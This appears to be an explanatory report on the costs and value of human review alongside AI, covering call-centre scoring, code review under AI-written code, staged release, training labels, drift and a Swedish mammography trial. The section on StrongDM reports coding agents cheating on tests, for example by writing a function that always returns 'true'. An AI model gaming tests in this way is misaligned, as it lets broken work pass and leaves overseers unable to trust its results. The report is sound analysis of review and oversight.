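Call centres traditionally check quality by having a supervisor listen to a few percent of calls, often fewer than five a month for each agent. That is too few to judge an agent, because one who mishandles one call in ten has a 59% chance of having no bad calls in a sample of five.

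Software can now transcribe every call and score it against a checklist, such as whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity and gave the right refund policy. Suppose a centre takes 1,000 six-minute calls, of which 20 go badly. At $40 an hour, a supervisor's time to listen to one call costs $4. Scoring a transcript with a mid-priced model costs about 1 cent, and we assume transcription adds 3 cents. Suppose also that the software flags 80% of the bad calls and 5% of the good ones, and that supervisors listen to every flagged call.

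| Method | Calls a person hears | Cost | Bad calls found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3% | 30 | $120 | 0.6 on average |
| Software scores all, people check flagged calls | 65 | $300 | 16 |

The total cost is higher, but the cost per bad call found drops from $200 to about $19. Three-quarters of the flagged calls are false alarms, so a centre that disciplined agents on the software's score alone would punish many for good calls. Errors could also be more common on calls with some accents, which speech recognition often transcribes less accurately.

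Supervisors still need to listen to some of the calls that the software passed, because those include four of the 20 bad ones. Scoring every call also makes it tempting to train agents to do whatever the checklist measures. An agent can confirm the caller's identity, quote the right policy and thank the caller by name without solving the problem. The best evidence of that failure is that the customer calls again.

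## What happens when software is written faster than people can review it?

Changes wait longer for a reviewer, and more of them go live without one. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which draws on activity records from 22,000 developers, reports that the median time a change spends in review rose more than fivefold as teams went from their lowest use of AI to their highest. Teams also merged 31% more changes that neither a person nor an AI system had reviewed. A few companies have dropped human code review. Dropping it is easier to justify in software than in insurance, because tests take few resources to run and a firm can undo many mistakes within minutes.

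### How a change reaches users

A developer edits a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and opens a pull request, a request for colleagues to accept the change. Automated tests run on the change, often within minutes. One or two colleagues read the altered lines, ask questions, and approve the change or send it back. Once they approve it, the developer merges it into the main branch, the shared version of the code, which the company deploys to users. Reviewers look for bugs and for code that will be hard to maintain, and they learn how the system works as they read.

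AI has sped up writing code far more than reading it. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If a colleague needed ten minutes to read an engineer's daily output in 2024, reading 45 times as much would take seven and a half hours.

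Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI also wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The two companies' figures measure different things. If an engineer requests a change, corrects it twice and approves it, the AI system may have written all of the code even though a person steered the work.

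Most firms are less automated. In Faros' data from March 2026, AI agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own.

### Measurements of the bottleneck

Most of the figures come from companies that sell tools for the problem they measure. Faros, GitClear and DX sell software that tracks engineering work, and CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) uses records from the company's own testing service. DORA, a Google research programme summarised in *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), relies mainly on surveys, as does LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026). Nobody ran an experiment, so AI may not have caused all of these changes.

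| Source | Evidence | Code produced | Review | Releases and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faros, March 2026 | Vendor's activity records | 16% more merged changes per developer; changes 51% larger | Median wait for first review up 157%; median time in review up 442% | Bugs per change up 29%; deployments down about 11% |
| CircleCI, September 2025 | Vendor's test records, median team | Test runs on branches up 15% | Not measured | Runs on the main branch down 7% |
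| CircleCI, second quarter of 2026 | Vendor's test records, median team | Test runs on branches up 7.7% | Not measured | Runs on the main branch flat |
| DX, November 2024 to February 2026 | Vendor's activity records | Merged changes up 10% to 15% | – | – |
| GitClear, January 2026 | Vendor's code records | Heavy AI users produce 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users | Review time grows roughly in line with output | Nine times as much code churn |
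| DORA, from Harvey, 2025 | Survey | Higher throughput | – | Often less stable |
| LeadDev, April 2026 | Survey | Releases larger for 32%, smaller for 5% | Longer for 29%, shorter for 24%, unchanged for 47% | – |

In Faros' data, the average time in review tripled while merged changes per developer rose 16%. By Little's law, about 3.5 times as many changes would then be in review at any moment. Faros also reports a 31% rise in unreviewed merges. If that figure is a count, much of the rise reflects the larger number of merges, and the share of merges that went unreviewed rose only about 13%.

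Faros also reports that incidents per merged change rose 243%, while monthly incidents rose 58%. With 16% more merges per developer, the first figure would imply about four times as many incidents a month. The figures may conflict because each measure covers a different set of companies, but the 243% is still a poor basis for a decision. Faros compares each team's quarters of lowest AI use with its quarters of highest use, so other changes between those periods, such as layoffs or new products, could also affect the results.

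CircleCI's records suggest that the typical team writes more code without shipping more of it. Bowley argues in *More code, less delivery* that only main-branch activity meaningfully measures throughput, since work on other branches may never reach users. Even main-branch runs are an imperfect measure, because rerunning a failed test adds another run. The bottleneck may also be failing tests rather than slow reviewers. About 29% of main-branch runs failed in September 2025 and 23% in the second quarter of 2026.

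*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitClear data showing that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users, but only about 12% more than they produced a year earlier. The developers who now use AI every day probably already produced more than their colleagues, so the 12% may be the better estimate of their reviewers' extra work. Osmani mixes the two comparisons in concluding that people must review four times the code for a tenth more value. LeadDev's account of the same research reports that the heaviest AI users needed slightly less review time for each unit of lasting code.

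The amount of code to review has grown at some companies. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites figures from Meta, where developers submitted 51% more changes over a year and each change contained 106% more lines, for about three times as much code in total. Houck also cites research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review, or 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week. If that was once enough, reviewing three times as much code would take nearly nine hours a week.

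Surveys disagree about how common the problem is. In a later LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored that survey. *Balancing AI tensions* (Baolin and Harvey) cites a qualitative analysis of software engineers at large organisations, which found that the time they save on writing code often goes into checking it.

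AI review may not be enough to help developers keep up with code review. In a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up (Murphy-Hill, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). This doesn't prove that AI review is useless, because the teams with the worst backlogs may have been the most eager to try it. Developers found it more helpful when the company gave people time for review, made authors check more of their own work first, and directed reviewers to the most important concerns.

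The evidence that people have more code to review is fairly consistent, but there is weaker evidence that AI has made the finished software worse.

### Reading only the risky changes

The least drastic response is to match the amount of review to the damage a failure could do. Osmani would give a simple settings change an automated check and a glance. A change to the payment system would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who knows that system. Faros recommends a similar policy and would let AI agents review low-risk code, as long as something reviews every change.

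A team that sorts changes by risk has to admit that many human reviews achieve little. When Anthropic introduced its AI code reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received a substantive review rose from 16% to 54%, according to Osmani. Before that, most changes had received little more than a quick approval. A team that stops requiring those approvals loses less scrutiny than one would expect from its formal review rate.

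Software can do some of the sorting based on the type and number of files in a change. Osmani describes a study of 33,707 changes by AI agents in which such signals predicted how much effort each review would take. But effort isn't the same as risk, since a one-line edit to a password check takes a minute to read and can expose every account.

People can also review the plan instead of the code. Some teams have engineers agree on the purpose, limits and tests of a change before an AI agent starts writing. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) suggests that teams have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. If a reviewer learns that nobody wanted a feature only after the code is finished, the most effort has already been wasted.

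### Dropping human reading

In July 2025, StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to servers and databases, formed a team in which people may not write or review code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains how the team checks the results. Its AI agents soon learned to cheat on ordinary tests, for example by writing a function that always returned "true". The team therefore writes scenarios that describe what users should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the codebase, where the agents can't rewrite them. An AI model judges what share of the runs through these scenarios would satisfy a user.

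The team also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services. This is a much stronger check than asking an agent whether its own code looks right, because an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the system that wrote the code. In Kerner's article, 47% of respondents said their organisations ask agents to check their own code.

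McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, which is more than the $744 an engineer costs for an eight-hour day at the $93 an hour worked out earlier. That covers writing the code as well as checking it, so the arrangement can still save money if each engineer gets far more done. Willison (2026), an independent developer, saw a demonstration, but McCarthy gives no failure rate to compare with that of a team that reads its code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the imitation services, which makes it hard to trace responsibility for a fault.

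OpenAI tried a less strict version on an internal product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that three engineers, later seven, directed the company's Codex agents to produce about a million lines of code in five months. People could review changes but did not have to, and AI reviewed nearly all of them. At 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines would take 2,500 hours, almost the entire working time of the original three engineers over those five months.

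Lopopolo argues for merging quickly because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though he adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced less code. Repairs took up some of the time saved on review. The team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor AI code until it wrote down its standards and had agents do most of the cleaning. OpenAI sells Codex, so it has an interest in the result. The product also had only internal users and some outside testers, and Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

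### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a March 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon now required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Four serious incidents had hit Amazon's shopping site in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was later removed.

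Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a broader 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. If the rule applied whether or not AI had helped, it could be consistent with Amazon's denial. It would also make more sense than a rule based on who wrote the code, because a broken checkout costs the company the same either way.

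*Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* quotes Business Insider's report on a 2 March incident. An internal review found that Amazon's AI tool Q had contributed to the incident. At an assumed profit of $5 an order, losing 120,000 orders would cost $600,000. If each of the 335 systems had one change per working day, and the second review took a senior engineer an hour at $150, the reset would cost about $3.2 million. It would have to prevent more than five such incidents to pay for itself. That is possible for a company that had just experienced four serious incidents in a week, but a permanent rule would be harder to justify.

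### Tests, staged release and rollback

Tests give software an advantage over most of the work described so far. Unlike an insurer, who has no known right answer to check a new claim against, a developer can write a test once and run it on every later change. CircleCI's median test run took 2.2 minutes in 2025. But tests check only what somebody thought to specify.

Staged release limits the damage from what the tests miss. The company first gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users and watches for errors. If the numbers look normal, it gradually includes everyone. If not, it restores the previous version, which engineers call a rollback. The loss from a failure is roughly

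loss = cost per hour with all users affected × share of users affected × hours until the fix + repair

Suppose a fault in an online shop's checkout costs $20,000 an hour in lost sales when everyone has the new version. Without rollback, engineers need three hours to fix it and their time costs $600, for a total of $60,600. With staged release, the fault reaches 1% of users for half an hour, so the shop loses $100 in sales and the total, including the same $600 for repairs, is $700.

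*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that in DORA's model, the failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a firm adopts AI. An hour of senior review costs $150. Suppose it catches half of the faults that the tests miss, and that 6% of changes would fail without it. By the earlier rule, the review pays if 0.06 × 0.5 × the loss per failure exceeds $150, so the loss must be above $5,000.

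| Release method | Average loss per failure | Expected loss per change | Loss prevented by review | Gain after paying $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone, no rollback | $60,600 | $3,636 | $1,818 | $1,668 |
| Staged, every failure rolled back in time | $700 | $42 | $21 | −$129 |
| Staged, 5% of failures missed | $3,695 | $222 | $111 | −$39 |
| Staged, 10% of failures missed | $6,690 | $401 | $201 | $51 |

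A senior engineer's hour of review is worth about 12 times its cost without rollback, but only about a seventh of its cost if rollback always works. Review breaks even when staged release misses about 7% of failures, which then reach everyone and cost the full $60,600. Delay raises the break-even rate. If waiting a day for a reviewer costs the firm another $100, the review in the last row loses $49 instead of gaining $51.

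The disputed measurements matter because whether review is worth its cost also depends on the failure rate. If that rate had risen from 5% to about 17%, matching the increase in Faros' incidents per change, review would be worth its cost if staged release missed at least about 2% of failures.

A small first stage of a release can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the first stage handles 10,000 requests, there is a 37% chance that the fault won't appear. A longer or larger first stage would catch more faults but expose more users to them.

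### Where reading the code still pays

Security flaws often produce no errors that monitoring can detect. A faulty access check works normally for honest customers, so the company releases it to everyone, and rolling back the change can't retrieve records that an attacker has already copied. If a breach costs $1 million and a reviewer catches half of the flaws that would lead to one, an hour of review pays for itself when more than about one change in 3,300 contains such a flaw.

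Tests may not help if the AI system that wrote the code also wrote them. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, warns that such tests can confirm the system's faulty logic. Osmani cites a CodeRabbit study of 470 open-source changes, in which security problems were 1.5 to 2 times as common in changes written with AI. CodeRabbit has a commercial reason to emphasise these problems, but the losses above would justify an hour's review even for access checks written by people.

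Rollback may not fix data loss either. Restoring yesterday's code doesn't bring back customer records that today's code deleted, or recall payments it has sent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the live data and the backups. The first remedy is to keep backups where AI agents have no permission to change them, which costs less than having people read every change. A firm can then require human review for the small number of changes that delete or convert stored data.

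The third exception is a gradual loss of understanding. Reviewers learn the system by reading its code, and a team that stops reviewing may find during an outage that nobody knows how the broken part works. In the November LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. If poor understanding lengthens the example's three-hour repair to nine hours, an hour of review becomes worthwhile once staged release misses about 2.4% of failures, instead of 7%.

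Firms have other ways to keep that knowledge besides reading every line. Osmani suggests having AI agents record their goals and the options they rejected. OpenAI's team keeps its plans and design decisions alongside the code, mainly so that later agents can use them. A firm can check whether such records are enough by planting a fault in a test copy of the system and timing its engineers as they repair it.

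## What is lost when reviewers stop producing labels and error reports?

A firm that dismisses its reviewers also loses the labels it uses to train and test its AI system. This does no harm at first, because the system makes the same decisions the day after the reviewers leave. The harm comes later, when the cases change and nobody has the evidence to correct the system, or even to notice that it is making more mistakes. But a small team can often supply most of the useful labels, so this is usually a reason to keep some reviewers, and rarely to review every case.

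### Adding the label to the value of a review

Each review yields a verdict on one case and a label that may improve later decisions. With V as the value of the label, the review rule becomes

p × d × L + V > c

If retraining the system on n labels prevents E errors before the next retraining, then V averages E × L / n.

A firm might pay $2 to review a case that has a 3.75% chance of error. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and each error costs $50, the review prevents $1.50 in losses on average, so it appears to lose the firm 50 cents. But each review also produces a label. If retraining on 10,000 of these labels lowers the error rate on the next million decisions from 2% to 1.98%, it prevents 200 errors and saves $10,000, or $1 per label. Each review is then worth $2.50, and the firm gains 50 cents on it.

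Directly measuring an improvement that small would take well over a million checks, so a manager who counts only corrected cases will probably leave it out of the budget.

The label's value also depends on how many decisions the system makes before the next retraining. If it makes only 100,000, the same improvement is worth 10 cents a label, and the review loses money. Later labels usually improve the system less. If a second batch of 10,000 prevents only 80 errors per million decisions, each label is worth 40 cents, and the firm loses 10 cents on every review.

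Lykouris and Weng distinguish uncertainty that more labels can reduce from uncertainty that they can't. Suppose an AI system detects an ambiguous phrase in a post, and 40% of posts with that phrase are harmful. The first few hundred labels establish that rate. Another thousand won't reveal which posts are harmful, although a person who reads a post in context may be able to tell. At that point, reviewers' verdicts are still useful for deciding individual posts, but have almost no value as labels. Labels also arrive late when reviewers are busy because, as Saketos and colleagues note, the system can learn from a case only after it has passed through the queue.

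Reviewers can also explain what went wrong. A label records that the AI system refused a valid claim, while an error report might add that the system reads a handwritten 1 as a 7. That detail could lead to a fix for thousands of claims. But someone has to receive the report. Harrison Dupré reports that one Meta employee described repeatedly trying to contact teams about an issue and finding that the company had disbanded them.

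### Choosing the cases that teach the most

In active learning, reviewers label the cases where the AI system's scores are least certain, the firm retrains the system, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest problem, finding the cut-off between good and bad cases on a single scale, each well-chosen label halves the range where the cut-off could be. According to MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, the error can in theory shrink in proportion to 1/2ⁿ with n labels chosen this way, compared with 1/n for random sampling, so ten chosen labels could reduce error as much as about a thousand random ones. Gains are smaller in practice, and retraining a large model after every label costs too much, so firms choose cases to label in batches.

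Active learning helps most when violations are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a moderation classifier. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm. At $2 a label, finding one such prompt by random sampling would cost about $5,000. Active learning found up to 22 times as many examples of rare violations, which could reduce the cost to as little as about $230.

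*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes an even larger reduction in labels, reported by Google. A language model first labelled a large pool of cases, software found the areas where its "yes" and "no" answers overlapped, and experts judged only those cases. Between 250 and 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 from crowd workers, and the resulting models agreed with experts 55% to 65% better. Google changed both the choice of cases and the people who labelled them, so the result can't be attributed to active learning alone. Still, at $20 each, 450 expert labels would cost a firm only $9,000.

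The cases most useful for training an AI system give a misleading error rate when used for an audit. Reviewers might find that the system is wrong on 40% of its least certain cases when its overall error rate is 2%. OpenAI therefore drew some prompts at random, some from those with high scores for a violation, and some from those with scores near 50%. The random share kept some of the data representative of real traffic. An audit still needs its own random sample or the weighting described earlier.

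### Outcomes that nobody sees

A moderator can read a removed post a week later and judge whether it broke the rules, but nobody can check whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, because the loan was never made. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Similarly, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a card issuer may learn that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approves the purchase.

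A lender can see from its records which approved loans went bad, but not which refused loans would have been repaid. An AI system retrained on those records gets no evidence that its refusals were too strict. The gap also makes a replacement system hard to test, because the test data come from the decision process that the replacement is meant to improve, as D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

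Filling in missing outcomes from similar approved cases can mislead. For example, a judge may have released only one of two defendants with identical records because of something said in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when decision-makers use information missing from the data, researchers can in general only put bounds on how well an algorithm would perform. A precise estimate requires that the recorded facts account for who was released, and that every type of case had some chance of release.

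Lakkaraju and co-authors instead used differences between judges, in a method they called contraction. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, a stricter judge releases 70 of 100, and defendants are assigned to judges at random. Researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm pick the 20 riskiest to detain. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the strict judge's 70. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts that algorithms outperformed some judges on this test. But the method can't assess defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, and it needs several human decision-makers who disagree. A firm that has replaced them all with one AI system no longer has that variation.

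In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) propose using expert agreement to fill in some of the missing labels. If nearly every expert would refuse a certain kind of case, the system treats refusal as correct. This is reasonable when the experts are right, but any prejudice they share becomes part of the training data.

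The most direct remedy is to choose some cases at random and find out the truth. For removed posts, a person can review the sample, which would cost $2,000 for 1,000 posts at $2 each. A person who rereads a refused loan application can only predict whether the borrower would repay, so the lender has to approve some of the loans it would have refused. Suppose it approves 200 at random, earning $500 on each loan repaid and losing $3,000 on each default. If 20% default, the experiment costs $40,000, or $200 a label.

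For that price, the lender learns that its refusals are right on average, since these loans lose money whenever more than about 14% default. The experiment could pay for itself if it finds a group of refused applicants who would be profitable. If a quarter of 10,000 refused applicants have a true default rate of 8%, lending to them would earn about $550,000 a year. But only about 50 of the 200 trial loans would go to that group, too few to estimate its default rate with confidence, so the lender would need a second, larger trial. Random approval is much harder to defend where a mistake could injure someone, as with bail or a medical test.

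### Drift

Drift is a change over time that makes an AI system less accurate or its standards out of date. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. Technological drift comes from a change to the model or its tools. Environmental drift comes from new kinds of cases, such as a new scam. Organisational drift happens when the firm or the law changes what counts as a right answer, so a decision that was correct one month may be wrong the next.

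In 2008, for example, Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate flu levels in the United States. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 it predicted more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded. Lazer and colleagues thought that changes to Google's search engine had probably contributed. They could measure the errors because doctors had kept reporting cases to the CDC. They also found that regularly recalibrating the system against those reports made it much more accurate. If the CDC had stopped collecting reports because Google's estimates were cheaper, the errors would have been much harder to detect.

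If the error rate of a system making ten million decisions a year drifts steadily from 2% to 3% over a year, the system makes 50,000 extra errors, which cost $2.5 million at $50 each. The 100 daily checks described earlier cost $73,000 a year. Comparing their results from the third quarter with those from the first would more likely than not reveal the rise, and an immediate fix would then avoid about $1.1 million of losses in the last quarter.

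Without labels, a firm can still watch for changes in the mix of cases, the AI system's confidence and the number of complaints. These signals can reveal a surge in unfamiliar documents, but they are less useful after a policy change, when the cases and the system's confidence may look the same.

AI systems can do part of the measuring. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) combines random sampling with labels from language models, but warns that the models' behaviour can drift, so people have to keep checking it. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a reference set of expert-labelled posts that Pinterest uses to test other reviewers and models. A fixed set is good for detecting changes in a model, but it can't reveal a new type of violation that it doesn't contain, so experts need to keep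 adding recent posts.

Newer methods also shorten the time between the first labels and a correction. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that looks up relevant examples when it judges an advert. This lets Google act on a new kind of violation within days, but somebody still has to recognise the first examples.

### Will people always be needed to label?

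Ansari and colleagues predict that they will. In their model, human data work builds up a stock of AI capability, and part of that stock wears out each year because of drift. The long-run share of all labour in this work is

share = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here δ is the fraction of capability lost each year, γ is the percentage rise in productivity from 1% more capability, α is capital's share of output and r is the discount rate. If δ is above zero, so is the share. The calculated share averages 5.85% across a range of assumed values, with most results between about 3% and 9%. The definition of the work is broad and includes auditing and handling exceptions as well as labelling.

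The share depends little on how fast capability declines. With the other values at the middle of their ranges, raising the annual loss from 8% to 25% increases the share only from 5.0% to 6.4%. Faster decline means more work to keep up, but also that each label stays useful for less time.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes its conclusion: capability wears out and only human labour can replace it, so some people must always do the work. If AI systems learned to adapt to new cases and rules without human labels, the result would no longer hold. The values of γ and δ are also assumptions. The paper refers to data from its authors' own online labour platform, which suggests a commercial interest in the answer.

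Catalini and colleagues predict that experts will train their own replacements, which they call the "Codifier's Curse". In their model,

growth in knowledge = research + βT

where T is the time experts spend on work such as checking AI output, and β is how efficiently the firm's systems capture what they do. When an adjuster resolves an unusual claim, the firm records the solution, and the AI system can handle the next claim like it. Each expert has a reason to accept the work anyway. If one refuses, another will take the pay, and the automation goes ahead regardless.

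The two forecasts differ mainly over whether captured knowledge lasts. Catalini and colleagues' equation has no term for knowledge wearing out, so every correction permanently reduces the work left for people. In Ansari and colleagues' model, if capability wears out at 16.5% a year, the middle of their range, it halves in less than four years once the work stops. Both forecasts could be right about different tasks. An adjuster who teaches a system to handle hail damage may lose that work for good, while the firm hires someone else to label claims for a new kind of battery fire. Ansari and colleagues expect work to shift from settled tasks to new ones in this way, but the shift may not help the adjuster.

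Meta's language models, which have taken over about half of its human review requests, may be an example of the curse. According to heise, Meta trained them partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, while The Decoder describes the training data more broadly as past decisions by human reviewers. When Meta moved from Gemini to its own model, it could presumably reuse the old labels without paying the people who made them. But neither report shows how much the labels helped, and a capable model may have needed little more than the written policy.

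Meta says that people still train its AI systems and monitor their performance, which fits the forecast that human work will last, but it's unclear how many people this takes. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) reports that Meta forced engineers to label data before layoffs, though this doesn't show that Meta used their labels to replace them.

### When labels repeat the AI system's mistakes

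Appeal decisions are a biased source of training data because they cover only posts that somebody cared enough to contest. They are even worse training data when AI makes them, and Constantin found that AI often decided appeals against Meta bans. If the second system repeats the first one's mistake and the company stores the result as a label, its records will show the mistaken ban as correct.

Human reviewers can have the same effect by copying the AI system's suggestions. Suppose the system is wrong on 500 of 10,000 cases. Reviewers who judge every case for themselves and catch 80% of the errors leave 100 wrong labels. If they accept the suggestion without checking it in half the cases, they leave 300. The measured error rate falls from 4% to 2%, so the system appears to have improved, and retraining on these labels teaches it to repeat the 300 mistakes. These mistakes harm training more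 than random ones, which partly cancel out.

A firm can measure how much reviewers copy the AI's suggestion by hiding it in a random 5% of cases. If each of those 500 reviews then takes three minutes instead of one, the extra time costs about $670. In the example, reviewers would find about 20 errors in those cases, compared with 10 in 500 cases where they saw the suggestion.

Catching ordinary carelessness requires a different check, because auditing random prompts can miss it. So few prompts involve self-harm that a reviewer who marked everything harmless would agree with an auditor on 99.96% of random prompts in that category. Markov and colleagues therefore audited, in each category, ten prompts that reviewers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier rated as probable violations. They also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other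 half. They flagged cases where a model's prediction differed from the label, then audited some of them. If more than 30% of the audited cases had wrong labels, people relabelled all the flagged cases.

Examples written by AI can replace some human labels if people control their quality. OpenAI's early classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. Adding 69,000 artificial examples, built from templates that people had designed to correct such errors, raised its score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. But the classifier got worse when Markov and colleagues added a much larger set of examples written by GPT-3, with unchecked labels. Current models would probably write better examples, but a firm would still need some reliable human labels to check whether they helped.

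## When does AI make human review cheaper, and when does it replace it?

AI makes human review cheaper when it shortens each check or picks out the cases worth checking. An AI reviewer can replace people when it catches enough errors by itself. Whether it makes the same mistakes as the AI system it checks matters more than its price, which is usually a few cents a case.

### Three uses and their costs

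In the first use, a person still checks every case, but AI gathers the evidence or suggests a verdict, so each check is quicker. In the second, AI ranks the cases by risk and people check only the riskiest. In the third, an AI reviewer approves or rejects each decision alone. Including the losses from errors that escape, the costs per case are

faster checks = a + c₁ + p(1 − d)L

AI picks the cases = a + hc + p(1 − gd)L

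AI reviewer alone = a + (1 − p)fM + p(1 − s)L

Here a is the price of the AI, c the cost of an ordinary review and c₁ the cost of a faster one. As before, p is the chance of error, d the reviewers' detection rate and L the loss per error. When AI picks which cases people review, it sends them a share h of all cases, which contains a share g of the errors. An AI reviewer working alone catches a share s of the errors and rejects a share f of the correct decisions, and each correct decision it rejects costs M.

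Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong, the AI costs 4.4 cents a case, and human reviewers catch 80% of errors. An ordinary review costs $2.00 and a faster one 67 cents. The riskiest tenth of cases contains 80% of the errors. The AI reviewer catches half of the errors and rejects 1% of correct decisions, and each of these mistaken rejections costs $5 to fix.

| Loss per error | No review | People check everything, unaided | People check everything, faster | People check the riskiest tenth | AI reviewer alone |
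|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.10 | $2.02 | $0.73 | $0.28 | $0.14 |
| $20 | $0.40 | $2.08 | $0.79 | $0.39 | $0.29 |
| $100 | $2.00 | $2.40 | $1.11 | $0.96 | $1.09 |
| $500 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $2.71 | $3.84 | $5.09 |

At $100 an error, unaided review of every case costs more than it saves, but either kind of AI help makes human review worthwhile. Having people check the riskiest cases becomes cheaper than the AI reviewer alone when the loss per error exceeds

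(hc − (1 − p)fM) / (p(gd − s))

which is $54 here. Faster checks of every case take over when it exceeds

(c₁ − hc) / (pd(1 − g))

or $146. Below about $9, the firm does best with no review at all.

A firm can also combine the first two uses. If AI picks the riskiest tenth and also cuts the cost of each of those reviews to 67 cents, the AI reviewer alone is never the cheapest option in this example. If an error costs less than about $9, skipping review is cheapest. Above that, the human checks cost less than the errors the AI reviewer would miss.

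### Why cheaper checks can mean more checking

If each error costs $50, cutting the cost of a review from $2.00 to $0.67 lowers the threshold for review from a 5% chance of error to 1.7%. Suppose 5% of cases are above the first threshold and 20% are above the second. Out of 100,000 cases, reviewers would go from checking 5,000 for three minutes each (250 hours) to checking 20,000 for one minute each (333 hours). Total review time rises whenever the number of cases worth checking grows by a larger factor than the speed of each check.

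The same thing can happen within a single case. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The best time to spend is

V = κ ln(q(C − R) / κ)

where q is the chance of an error, C the cost of an escaped error in minutes and R the time to repair one that the checker finds. In Lijo's example, C is 600 minutes and R is 10.

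If tools halve κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for a draft with a 10% chance of error falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. For a draft with a 1% chance, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking now catches enough errors per minute to justify a longer check. Either way, the share of drafts that go out with an error halves, from 0.85% to 0.42%. If κ stayed at 5 minutes, a more accurate AI system would not lower this share until its own error rate fell below 0.85%. Until then, a worker who checks optimally would finish sooner by checking better drafts less, but the same share would go out with an error.

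### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for the first two uses comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but that difference could be due to chance.

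In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the group without AI. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had found the same reduction. The AI group had only seven more false alarms.

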